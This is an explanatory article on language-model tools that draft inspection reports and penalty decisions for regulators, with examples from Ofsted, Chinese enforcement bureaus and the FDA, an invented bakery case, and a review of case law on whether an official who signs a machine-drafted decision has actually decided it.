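# AI Tools That Draft Administrative Decisions for Regulators: Human Oversight and Legal Safeguards

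## What a drafting tool does between the inspection and the decision

A drafting tool for administrative decisions is language-model software that writes the proposed text of a report, penalty notice or decision for a public official to edit and sign. An administrative decision is a binding act by a public authority in an individual case, such as a fine, an improvement order or the withdrawal of a licence. Some regulators are already building or using these tools. Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, an official record from the inspectorate of schools and children's services in England, describes one that suggests wording for reports on children's homes, and OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* mentions another at Peru's water regulator. Most of the legal questions about these tools arise from their role in a procedure much older than the software.

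### From the visit to a binding decision

An inspector returns from a visit with several kinds of evidence. *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) governs food inspections in the European Union. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, lists the methods inspectors can use: examining premises and equipment, reading documents, interviewing the operator and staff, verifying measurements and taking samples. The authority must keep a written record of every check, including its purpose, methods and outcome, and must promptly inform the business in writing of any breach. The inspection file consists of the notes, photographs, measurements, documents and statements. The inspected party is the business, institution or person the inspection concerns.

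The authority moves from evidence to findings, which are statements of fact that it treats as proved. For example, a photograph of a thermometer may be evidence for the finding that the cold store was at 9 degrees. Someone first has to ask when the inspector took the photograph, whether the thermometer worked and what else was going on in the room. The next step is legal classification, in which the official looks for a rule that the facts break and checks that it covers this kind of business and was in force on the day. A mistake at this step can undo a case even if the findings are sound.

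The authority then picks a measure. The law often gives it discretion over whether to act, which measure to take and how severe it should be. The measures in the EU regulation range from corrected labels to closure of the business and withdrawal of its approval, and the authority must take account of the nature of the breach and the operator's past record. British workplace-safety inspectors can issue an improvement notice or a prohibition notice, and in some cases they prosecute. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to keep those choices consistent, but says expressly that it is a guide and not a strict set of rules. It can also be hard to decide whether to punish at all. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for language models in environmental enforcement, lists minor violations, breaches that the firm corrected in time, thin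 evidence and unclear responsibility as the difficult cases.

Before deciding, the authority usually tells the inspected party its findings and what it intends to do, and the party replies. The reply can change the facts of the case. HWL Ebsworth's *A quick guide to good administrative decision making*, from an Australian law firm, lists submissions by the person concerned among the sources a decision-maker uses to establish the facts. Inspected parties may now also use a language model to write their replies. MHRA's *Use of AI for GxP inspection responses* (2026), from the British medicines regulator, describes one such reply. Staff from several disciplines had to review it and go back through the agency's earlier guidance, and handling time rose from around 4 hours to over 20.

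The procedure ends with a decision and the reasons for it. The signing official, who legally takes the decision and answers for it, may be the inspector or a superior who never saw the premises. Clayton Utz's *Public law essentials 06 statements of reasons* summarises an Australian federal statute under which a person entitled to go to court over a decision can request a statement of the findings on material questions of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. A reader can then trace the measure back to the rule, the facts and the evidence, and identify any step that is unsupported. The EU regulation also requires written reasons, along with information on any right of appeal, the procedure and the time limits. On appeal, a superior authority, tribunal or court reviews the decision within the limits set by law.

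### How the tool produces a draft

*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* (Pesch, 2025) sketches the process for a building permit. The applicant files the documents electronically, staff feed them into the system, the model drafts a complete decision with an explanation, and an official checks it. The official may then issue the draft unchanged, an altered version or a completely different decision. For an inspection, the evidence replaces the application.

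A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by repeatedly adding a probable next word. This produces fluent sentences, but the patterns in other documents may offer little help in getting the facts about a particular cold store right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests are another cause of error, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well on them reward plausible guesses.

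In Pesch's example, a data protection authority fines a company because it lacked valid consent, and the consent was invalid because the form had a pre-ticked box. A model could produce the same sentence imposing the fine, word for word, because the phrase "pre-ticked box" often appears with that sentence in old decisions.

The process begins when someone loads the inspection file. Ofsted's inspectors export their written evidence as a PDF, while Peruvian inspectors record variables in tables. The tool cannot use anything missing from the file, such as a remark the inspector heard but did not write down. If it accepts only text, it cannot use the photographs either.

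Next the tool extracts the facts. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt, or written instruction, for a model to extract the date, address, occupation and injury severity from US workplace-accident reports, classify each accident using a list of 43 categories and return the result in a fixed format. Fixed fields are easy to process and check, but a remark that fits no field can be lost.

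Letting the model judge what matters is not a reliable fix. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models helped trace themes through a case. But the models could not correctly identify which casenotes were relevant to the goals set for the family, and they did worse as cases grew more complex. Inspection files differ from family casework, but they too contain single lines that change what a measurement means.

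The tool also needs the relevant law. A common design, called retrieval-augmented generation, searches a store of statutes, permit conditions or guidance for passages that seem to fit the case and adds them to the prompt. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a system that screens pollution events at a coke plant. Its prompt tells the model to cite only the permit conditions that the search returned, not to infer others, and to state whether a relevant condition is missing. The resulting report has a section for data gaps. These instructions are sensible, but a model can follow them and still cite a rule meant for another kind of business if the search returns it.

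Some models invent law far more often than others. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. When citing from memory, the 13 proprietary models had fabrication rates at or near zero, whereas one family of small Thai models invented between 2 and 24 percent of the sections it cited. These rates count only citations to laws or sections that do not exist, so they exclude real provisions that are irrelevant to the case and misreadings of relevant ones. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that even with the authoritative text in its prompt, a model may distort it in language that looks stylistically correct.

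Once the tool has the facts and rules, it drafts the decision, often through a chain of prompts. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) separates report writing from the safety assessment, on the grounds that language models do best with one reasoning task at a time, and uses a preset format to make the report complete. Ofsted's tool runs drafting prompts first and house-style prompts afterwards. A setting called "temperature" controls how often the model picks a less likely word, and a low value makes the output more predictable. Pesch notes that general-purpose models of the time often gave different answers to the same prompt, and that the differences could be substantive, so that one run might grant a permit and another refuse it. The official normally sees only one draft and has no indication of what a second run would have proposed.

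The tool's design determines who or what decides the outcome. Pesch distinguishes a system in which the language model writes freely, and so determines whether the permit is granted, from one in which another component fixes the result and the model only writes the text. A person can take the place of that component. Ofsted's inspectors, for example, must enter their judgement before the tool will generate anything. This prevents the draft from influencing their judgement, but the model then writes an argument for a conclusion already reached, and may leave out anything that counts against it.

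Finally, the official edits and signs the draft. Pesch describes this task as a thorough assessment of a proposed decision, whereas officials previously wrote the decision from scratch or assembled it from standard text blocks. Officials have to consult the file to write a decision from scratch, but they can check a finished draft without doing so unless the procedure requires it.

### Other software in the same offices

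Regulators use AI for some tasks that resemble drafting but raise different problems, such as choosing whom to inspect. The OECD describes an algorithm in the Italian province of Trento that predicts which applications for farm payments carry the highest risk, so that the paying agency can revise its criteria for sending inspectors. Such a system can be unfair. *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), the Ministry for Regulation's guidance for New Zealand's regulators, warns that predictive systems tend to repeat and amplify the bias in past decisions. But a bad prediction leads to a visit, where the inspector gathers new evidence and can report that nothing is wrong.

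Other tools answer legal questions. According to the same guidance, advisers who handle permit applications at New Zealand's Department of Conservation can ask an assistant about statutes and policies in plain language and get answers that cite the official documents. Many of those documents run to hundreds of pages, and slow manual searching had contributed to backlogs. A wrong answer can do harm, but the adviser still has to apply it to a case and so has at least one chance to notice that it does not fit.

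Under full automation, software issues the decision without an official first considering the individual case. Pesch argues that reasons generated by a language model cannot then satisfy the duty to give reasons, because they do not show which factors produced the result.

A drafting tool falls between a legal assistant and a fully automated decision. The official still decides and may reject every word, but starts from a draft in which the tool has already selected the facts, applied the law and proposed an outcome, combined in continuous prose. An official who disagrees with the outcome may have to reconsider the choice of facts, and the draft does not show which available facts the tool left out. When the official signs the draft, the authority adopts the tool's selection as its stated reasons.

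### The bakery: an invented example

The following case is invented, including its businesses, authority and legal rules. An inspector visits Linden Street Bakery. The cold store thermometer shows 9 degrees, above the Food Hygiene Order's limit of 5. She photographs the display and types in her notes: "Staff defrosting cold store at time of reading." Back at the office, she uploads the file. The tool drafts a fine of 3,000 euros for her head of department, who was not at the visit, to sign.

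The draft reads well but is wrong in three places. It omits the note about defrosting because the extraction prompt had fields for the room, the temperature and the limit, but none for circumstances. A reader would assume the cold store is normally at 9 degrees. The defrosting is relevant to whether there was an offence and how serious it was, even if it might not fully excuse the bakery.

The amount is also wrong. The tool started from 1,500 euros and doubled it for a repeat offence, after a search of the authority's register returned a breach from two years earlier. That breach took place at the premises of Linden Street Foods, a separate company with a similar name.

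Finally, the draft faults the bakery for having no automatic temperature log and cites section 21 of the Order. The draft quotes section 21 correctly, but that section applies only to warehouses that store food for other businesses.

Reading the draft closely will not reveal the errors, because each is based on something true. The reading was 9 degrees, someone did commit the earlier offence, and the section is in the statute book. To find the errors, the head of department has to check the inspector's notes, compare the company numbers in the register and read the clause that sets out whom section 21 binds. If the inspector had been signing the decision, she would probably have remembered the defrosting, though perhaps not the limits of section 21. The baker knows about the defrosting and knows that the bakery has no earlier offence, and could point out both in a reply, provided the authority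 first sends a notice setting out the facts it relies on.

### The case for drafting tools, and the worry

Inspectors spend hours on writing that they could spend on evaluation, and cases are delayed where files are long and staff are few. Ofsted expects its drafting tool to free time for evaluation or for more reports, and to make first drafts more consistent in style and quality, though it was still testing the tool when it published these expectations. Pesch sees the largest gains where officials must read large files or write extensive explanations. Text blocks suit standard cases but work poorly for unusual ones, whereas a model can write an explanation for the particular file, so the inspected party might receive fuller reasons than a hurried official would have written. Officials working without a tool also overlook notes, confuse companies and cite the wrong section, so a fair comparison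 is between the checked draft and what officials actually produce on their own.

The signature may become a formality. Pesch writes that it is tempting to issue a draft without proper scrutiny. A convincing explanation may also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The Ministry for Regulation calls a human in the process necessary but not sufficient. Proper checking also takes up some of the time that the tool saves. In its record, Ofsted expects more comparison of the draft with the inspection evidence than might have taken place before. An authority that introduced the tool to clear a backlog will feel some pressure to skip that comparison. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it did, because a draft that the head of department checked against the file and found correct looks the same as one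 that nobody checked.

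## Tools that inspectorates have built, from official records and news reports

Most of what outsiders know about drafting tools comes from the authorities that use them. Ofsted has published the longest official record, though its tool may never have drafted a published report. For most other tools, the public has only a short news item or a lawyer's notes from a conference.

### Ofsted's writing assistant

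Ofsted published a record of its drafting tool in November 2025 under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the UK government's format for telling the public about such tools. Under the planned procedure, the inspector completes the inspection of a children's home and reaches a judgement before opening the tool. She then enters the judgement on a web page and uploads her evidence. A script spells out common acronyms, and a small OpenAI model drafts three sections of the report, using a separate prompt for each. After further prompts apply the house style, the inspector receives a Word document with a notice at the top that says the text is a suggestion and explains her responsibilities. She edits the text, writes the remaining sections herself and passes the report to colleagues for quality assurance.

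The tool does not draft the requirements section, which tells the home what it must do to comply with the law. Ofsted says this section calls for judgement and decision-making "that must remain entirely with the inspector". It is also the part of the report closest to an administrative decision. However, this does not fully separate the tool from the decision, because a home that disputes a requirement may find the facts behind it in sections the tool drafted.

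Ofsted says in its discussion of appeals that the tool "has no influence on inspection functions", but it also lists the risk that AI-generated wording could influence regulatory findings. The second statement is more plausible because entering a judgement first fixes only the overall result, and a report also contains many smaller findings. An inspector who has decided that a home is good may not yet have decided how serious its late medication records were when the draft suggests an answer.

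The inspector must save the AI-generated draft unedited as version 1 in Ofsted's report management system. Version 2 contains her changes and the sections she wrote without the tool, so anyone with access to both versions can see every word she altered. But if the two are nearly identical, they do not show whether she checked the draft. To find a fact missing from both, an auditor would have to go back to the inspection evidence, which stays in Ofsted's existing systems and is not copied by the tool. Ofsted also intends to change the model and the prompts as better models appear, but it does not list either among the items saved with each draft.

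Ofsted tested the tool on synthetic evidence written by its own experts and real evidence from past inspections. It invited 14 responsible bodies and some local authorities to join a pilot using evidence behind reports published since April 2024, and set 20 cases for evaluation. A sample of 20 can expose a common fault but easily miss a rarer one. If one draft in 20 contained a serious error, there would be about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of finding none in 20 independent cases. Even if all 20 drafts had no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In a later phase, inspectors would run the tool on selected live inspections without publishing its output. Ofsted says it will compare quality with earlier report drafts and also look at running time and inspectors' satisfaction, neither of which measures accuracy.

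Ofsted expects several hundred runs a week if the tool goes live, which is surprisingly high. Ofsted's *Annual report and accounts 2025–26* (2026) records 5,330 regulatory inspections of children's social care settings of all kinds for the year, or about 100 a week. Unless Ofsted has a wider use in mind, the forecast implies several runs for each inspection. Low-temperature settings should produce similar text when the input is the same, but an inspector who adds evidence or enters a different judgement will get a different text. Ofsted does not explain whether inspectors must keep the drafts they discard, so version 1 might be an inspector's third or fourth attempt.

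Neither document shows the assistant in live use. In the November 2025 record, Ofsted describes it as in development, with a limited number of test users. In the annual report, which went to Parliament in July 2026, Ofsted says it "explored" AI tools during the year and will support their "ongoing development and introduction" in the next. It also reports a new service for writing inspection reports, part of its reform of education inspections, but does not describe that service as AI.

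Ofsted's data protection assessment of August 2025 concluded that testing was permissible, but that live use would need robust safeguards, clear accountability and demonstrable necessity. Ofsted planned a second assessment for the live product. The evidence concerns children in care and can include abuse, medical history and criminal records, so saving time may not be enough to show necessity.

### Summaries before the judgement

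Ofsted's *Survey Summarisation Tool*, a record from July 2026, describes a second tool, which inspectors would use earlier in the process. During an inspection, parents of pupils at state schools and learners at colleges answer surveys and can leave hundreds of written comments. Inspectors skim these on the first day and often read them closely in the evening, when they are tired. The tool takes a spreadsheet of comments, summarises them, lists themes with an estimate of how common each one is, and flags possible safeguarding concerns. Inspectors edit this text and add to the evidence what they consider useful.

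The inspector reads this tool's text before she has formed a judgement. Ofsted warns that the tool may miss a significant comment, and that the inspector may give the matter less weight because she trusts the tool to pick out what is important. Ofsted's main safeguard is that an inspector still reads every comment. This protects a parent whose single complaint fits no theme, but it also limits how much time the tool can save.

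Early tests used up to 800 synthetic comments, and later ones used real surveys away from live inspections. In a check for social bias, Ofsted found no negative targeting of particular groups, but the themes did not always reflect the diversity of the responses. Staff rewrote the prompts and report an improvement. Ofsted planned to test the tool on 20 to 30 surveys during real inspections in summer 2026. A quality assurance inspector would read the comments before running the tool, so that its output could not influence their reading. The lead inspector would see neither the tool nor its output.

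Ofsted had not yet decided how long to keep the AI output, and it warns that without a rule it may be hard to establish an authentic audit trail. The problem would grow if an authority used a summariser and a drafting tool together. An inspector might paste a machine summary into her evidence, and the drafting tool would then write from it. Version 1 would preserve the drafting tool's text but would not show what the summariser had left out. Ofsted's two tools currently serve different kinds of inspection, though it designed the summariser so that its use could later be extended to other kinds.

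Estyn, the Welsh education inspectorate, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that inspectors may use AI to draw initial themes from their evidence before they reach a judgement. It has also piloted AI-written versions of finished primary school reports for pupils. A missing theme may affect the judgement itself, whereas a mistake in a pupil version can mislead its readers but does not change the original report. Estyn says that inspectors review and edit every output.

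### Penalty decisions in China

Some Chinese authorities go further and use AI to draft penalty decisions. In Shenzhen, the environmental bureau of Luohu district uses such a tool in cases against builders who work outside permitted hours. These cases make up about 52.6 percent of the district's environmental caseload, according to *AI赋能生态环境执法，罗湖率先破题* (凌, 2026), an article on a Shenzhen news site. Officials used to write each notice and each decision separately, and the quality varied with their skill. The tool now extracts the key facts from the case file, matches them with legal provisions and generates a decision with reasons. An official then checks the draft against the circumstances of the case.

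Cases about working hours are a sensible place to start because they are frequent and similar, and usually depend on a few facts, such as where the site was, when the work took place and whether the builder had permission. Standard wording may also help ensure that builders who did the same thing are treated the same way. The difficult cases are those that look standard but are not, for example because the crew was making an emergency repair.

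The order of steps in Luohu differs from Ofsted's. 凌 mentions no point at which the official records a view before reading the draft, so the official may see the facts, the law and the proposed outcome all at once. The bureau also gathers evidence remotely, with AI video and drone patrols of building sites. In the bakery example, the inspector could have remembered that staff were defrosting the cold store. With remote enforcement, there may be no inspector who visited the site, so the builder has to supply anything the camera did not record.

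The bureau also uses AI to check the documents in closed cases. The system compares them with national, provincial and city standards for case files, covering completeness, correct use of law and compliance with procedure, and lists any problems. This check could catch a missing document or a skipped step, but only after the builder has received the penalty. A checker that reads the same incomplete file may also miss the same problems as the drafter. 凌 calls the drafts accurate in their use of law but gives no error rate, number of drafts or figure for how often officials change them. The article does not state whether the bureau keeps the unedited text. The bureau plans to extend AI to more of its enforcement work.

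*China's Jiangsu market regulator uses AI in investigations, penalty decisions* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that officials in Jiangsu province use AI to help investigate cases, identify gaps in the evidence and recommend a penalty. The search for gaps could protect the inspected party. A tool that prompted officials to check whether anyone had tested the thermometer, or what was happening in the cold store at the time, would have improved the case against the bakery or ended it. A recommended penalty affects the official's discretion, because he begins with one measure already in view.

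In Ningxia, a region in north-west China, the market regulator has built an "AI market-supervision assistant" on a large model that covers 80 local offices. 马 and 李 (2026), in *宁夏开发“AI市场监管助手”提升执法效率*, report that the assistant cut the time for an on-site inspection from three hours to under one, but they do not report that it drafts decisions. The time saving could come from faster paperwork and quicker access to rules, or from inspectors checking less. The case reached the newspapers because a Communist Party office responsible for the rule of law chose it as one of four model cases, and such an office has little reason to choose failures.

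### Warning letters at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes to companies whose advertising it considers unlawful. A warning letter alleges a significant violation, and an untitled letter a lesser one. Neither imposes a fine, but a company that ignores one risks further action. Turow writes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, published for the law firm Skadden, that FDA officials at a food and drug law conference in May 2026 acknowledged using AI in connection with untitled and warning letters about promotional material. Officials had previously said in public that the agency was not using AI for enforcement or external communications.

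"In connection with" could mean that AI screens advertisements for doubtful claims and an official writes the letter and its reasons, or that AI drafts the letter and an official adopts the reasons it gives. Turow does not specify which the officials meant. Either use is hard to reconcile with a denial that covered all enforcement, unless the agency changed its practice in between.

The agency has software that could draft such letters, an internal AI tool called Elsa. *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*, from another law firm, Sidley, lists document generation among the new features of the version launched that month. A new platform also combines 40 data sources, so staff don't have to upload documents by hand. The FDA says that its staff take part in each step of any work done with Elsa, and that the inputs, the analysis and the use of the output are all checked. Neither law firm reports how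 many letters involved AI or how often staff rejected its suggestions. Turow reports that the way the agency connects its models to data leaves an audit trail. Such a trail can show where a statement came from, but a reviewer would need other records to see whether an official checked it.

Steven Musser, who oversees food research at the agency, said that AI does not assess the quality of scientific evidence. A tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing whether the three were better studies. Its answers can also vary from one query to the next. Tiffany Branch, another senior official, said that AI introduces its own bias into enforcement letters, as human reviewers do. The only accuracy figure Turow reports, 98 percent, is for redacting confidential information from documents released to the public, and does not measure the accuracy of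 the letters companies receive.

Turow advises companies to examine letters for signs that AI contributed to the conclusions without human review, but this will be difficult from the text alone. Asking the agency which claim in the advertisement it objects to and what evidence it relies on is more useful, because a company can test the answer whether or not AI wrote the letter.

### An assistant that does not draft

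In September 2026 the Russian republic of Tatarstan launched an "Inspector's Assistant" inside a workplace messaging app. *В РТ запустили первый в России ИИ-сервис для инспекторов контрольных органов* (2026), by the regional news agency Татар-информ, describes two functions. Inspectors can ask about the rules in ordinary language and receive an answer with references to the legal texts, or a message that the database contains nothing relevant. The assistant also analyses inspection reports, finds the most frequent violations and turns them into risk indicators, which are signs that a business may be breaking the rules. The agency does not report that the assistant drafts decisions.

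The assistant therefore uses much of the same material as a drafting tool, but its output is used at a different point in the procedure. The inspector still has to apply the answer to the case, as permit advisers do with New Zealand's assistant. A poor risk indicator affects many businesses at once, though less directly. Indicators based on the violations inspectors find most often will also reflect where inspectors have looked, so a common violation that nobody checks for will never become an indicator. The ministries behind the tool plan to improve the calculation by using measurable characteristics and having experts review the results.

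The FDA has a pilot with a similar purpose, in which AI helps identify low-risk facilities for one-day inspections. According to Sidley, the agency had completed more than 40 of these inspections by May 2026. Most ended with no action. The tool may have identified low-risk facilities correctly, but inspectors also have less time to find problems on a shorter visit. They can extend a visit once on site.

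Татар-информ also reports that the Tatarstan assistant is so convenient that inspectors need no special training. Ofsted plans to train users of its writing assistant on prohibited uses, the tool's limits and who is responsible for the decision. Inspectors may need little instruction to ask a chatbot a question, but they need legal knowledge to recognize when its answer does not fit the case.

### Speed, agreement and accuracy

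Agencies know their own tools well but have an interest in making them sound successful. Ofsted's format at least includes a section on risks, which press items lack. *浙江嘉善：AI“助手”上岗 法制审核迈向“人机协同”新阶段* (2026), which the Jiashan county police (嘉善县公安局) in Zhejiang province supplied to a state news website, describes software that checks case files. In eight minutes, the software reviewed the file of a gambling case involving more than 30 people and produced nine comments. An officer then quickly completed a second review. The police do not report how many of the comments were right or whether the officer found problems the software had missed, so the article does not show whether the eight-minute review was sound.

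It is still useful to know how much time a tool saves, because an authority with a backlog may leave a dangerous business open for months. A faster procedure can therefore protect people even if no single decision improves. But the time spent checking drafts must be subtracted from the saving. If an official spends two hours less on writing and one hour more on comparing the draft with the file, the authority has gained one hour. If it reports a gain of two hours, either it left the checking time out of the calculation or nobody checked the draft.

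Some agencies also report how often people accept the machine's findings. The clearest example is a system in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, that checks public procurement tenders for unlawful conditions and signs of collusion between bidders. The city's trading centre developed it with the technology company iFLYTEK. According to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026), the system has audited about 36,000 tender documents since the start of 2025 and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses. Human experts later reviewed 657 of the monitored projects and unanimously adopted the system's findings in 91.17 percent of them, which works out to 599 projects. At least one expert presumably disagreed in the other 58.

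The 91 percent figure comes from experts reviewing the machine's findings, so it does not establish how accurate the system is. In one case that Xinhua describes, the system evaluated bids for a lift contract in 15 minutes, a task that would normally take five experts three and a half hours. The panel then examined its report and approved every conclusion. The experts may have agreed because the report was right, but also because checking a finished report is easier than evaluating the bids again and dissent requires an explanation.

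Agreement can also be high when a tool finds nothing. Suppose that 9 out of 100 tenders contain an unlawful clause and a useless tool passes all 100. Careful experts would agree with it in 91 cases, and experts who missed every unlawful clause would agree in all 100. The Hefei system flagged thousands of clauses, so it is clearly not useless in this way, but the percentage means little without knowing how many unlawful clauses it missed and how many of its warnings were false. Xinhua gives neither number and does not explain how the 657 projects were chosen.

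Other evidence from Hefei is better. In a sewer pipeline project, the system found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in bids that two companies had supposedly prepared independently. An official can check these matches by opening the two files, without trusting the model. Collusion still has to be inferred from them, and the companies may have an explanation. The 58 projects without unanimous adoption suggest that the experts did not simply approve everything.

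To measure accuracy, experts would have to examine a random sample of cases, including cases in which the tool found no problem, before seeing its output. The authority would then compare their findings with the tool's and investigate the differences, since the experts can also be wrong. Ofsted's 20 historic cases could support such a comparison because inspectors had written the original reports without the tool, but Ofsted published no results from them in its record.

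## What statutes and courts require of the official who signs

A fine can be correct in every detail and still be open to challenge if nobody with the power to impose it decided to do so. Few courts have ruled on whether an official who signs a decision drafted by a language model has made that decision, but courts have long dealt with officials who relied on clerks, examiners, form letters and credit scores. More recently, legislators have added rules on automated decisions, many of which apply only when a human contributed little or nothing.

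### Hearing and delegating

The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the rates that market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge, which the law allowed only after a full hearing. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence, had not considered their arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff. A lower court struck out these allegations, but the Supreme Court held that the Secretary had to answer them. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it.

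A drafting tool could do some of the sifting, but the appraisal remains the signing official's job, and she cannot do it from the draft alone. The Court also held that the Secretary's own account of his procedure was not conclusive. By the same logic, a standard closing sentence stating that the official has reviewed the file would not be conclusive. The principle is limited because it came from a statute that required a full hearing, and many inspection decisions follow a simpler procedure.

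Later rulings made the principle hard to enforce. The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, read the agencies' briefs and discussed findings drafted by his staff. In 1938 the Court set aside his order because the agencies had not had a fair chance to learn the government's case and answer it. It did not decide whether he had read enough. When the dispute returned for the fourth time in 1941, Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary, like a judge, should not have been questioned about how he studied the record. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) still allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

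A company can therefore rarely ask an American official whether she opened the photographs before she signed, but software logs may supply the evidence instead. If a log shows that she had a 90-page file open for forty seconds, a court can judge whether she read it without asking what she was thinking. The company would still have to obtain the log, and agencies tend to treat drafts and similar records as internal deliberation.

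English courts have been less strict about who may decide. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a senior official had made the decision without the minister personally considering it. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene wrote that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so an official's decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for choosing a suitable official. Regulators outside ministerial departments usually rely on written delegations instead.

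Unless a statute expressly allows a computer to decide, the safer view is that a person has to. Lord Greene also asked whether the official had directed his mind to the right matters, and a language model cannot meet that condition for him, even if a minister could arguably answer for well-chosen software as he does for officials. Parliament seems to have assumed that computers need separate treatment, since the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation.

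Officials can also let someone else make their decision without formally delegating it. In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect decided the case. A head of department who signs whatever the tool proposes is in a similar position, unlike a colleague who checks each draft and usually agrees, even though both may have the same approval rate.

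### The letter nobody read

The case closest to a machine-written decision is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), from the Federal Court of Australia. Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in late-payment interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to both men and agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax in a lump sum while the office considered the waiver. The officer then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. He never read the resulting letter, which a computer generated and which was sent from another location.

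The letter said that the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included the interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. According to Accountants Daily, the system did not let him customise the text or the interest calculation. Pintarich used the letter to borrow from his bank and paid on time. The office later refused to waive the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only a small part. Pintarich argued that the May 2016 decision was invalid because the office had already decided on the waiver in the letter and had no power to decide again.

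He lost by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But in their view, a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion on the waiver, and even believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to grant one so large. The judges accepted that people might see the result as unfair and might worry about relying on official letters, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

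Justice Kerr dissented. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote, because automated systems already produce decisions without human mental input. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He reasoned that an officer who dictates a letter, gets back a different text and signs it without checking has still made a decision, and he saw no difference here. He thought an agency should not be able to disown its letter by pointing to what its officer privately meant, and noted that the bank had lent money relying on this one. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

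The majority's test protected the agency in this case, although it may seem to guard against machine-made decisions. The only direct evidence of what Celantano had or had not concluded came from Celantano himself. A baker who received a machine-written fine that no official had read could try the same argument, that nobody had decided to fine her. To succeed, she would need evidence of an official's thoughts, which only the authority has. Under Kerr's approach, the fine would be a decision, or at least a purported one, so she could challenge it as unlawful, though probably only within the time limit.

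With most drafting tools, unlike the template in *Pintarich*, the official is supposed to see the text before it goes out. An official who reads a proposed fine and signs it has reached a conclusion about the fine, even if she checked nothing, so the majority would probably find that a decision exists. That decision may still be unlawful. If the official relied on another company's offence, as in the bakery example, a court could set the fine aside for a mistake of fact or for considering something irrelevant.

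Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but the majority held that the waiver was a separate matter and "required its own conclusion". This reasoning could extend to long drafts. If a draft imposes a fine and, four pages later, orders the bakery to install an automatic temperature log, an official who thought about the fine and skimmed the rest may have decided only on the fine. The extension is uncertain, because the majority said that its general account of decisions may not suit every legal issue. It would still be prudent for a tool to list each measure separately and require the official to confirm it.

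### Drafts that officials nearly always sign

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an official's signature takes a decision outside the article only if the official has the authority and competence to change the decision and has considered all the relevant data.

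The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A woman whose loan application had failed had asked SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision, but the referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could say it had merely prepared a decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

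There is a good case that the same reasoning applies to a draft that officials nearly always sign. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning and looked at what determined the outcome in practice, regardless of who formally took the last step. A draft penalty notice is closer to the final decision than a credit score, since it proposes both the measure and the reasons for it. If officials sign 99 of 100 drafts without opening the file, it would be odd to describe the tool as merely assisting them.

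But SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas one authority holds the file, runs the tool and signs the decision, so the gap in protection is smaller. An official can also check a draft in a way that a lender cannot check a score. She can compare the sentence about 9 degrees with the photograph, even though, as Pesch notes, nobody can trace with certainty how a language model got from a particular input to its output. And officials may sign nearly every draft because the drafts are good.

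A high signing rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not conclusive. An authority that signs 99 percent of its drafts may still be able to show that its officials open the evidence, spend a plausible amount of time on it and catch errors when there are any. If it can show none of this, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* applies fairly naturally, and the authority would need a law that authorises automated decisions.

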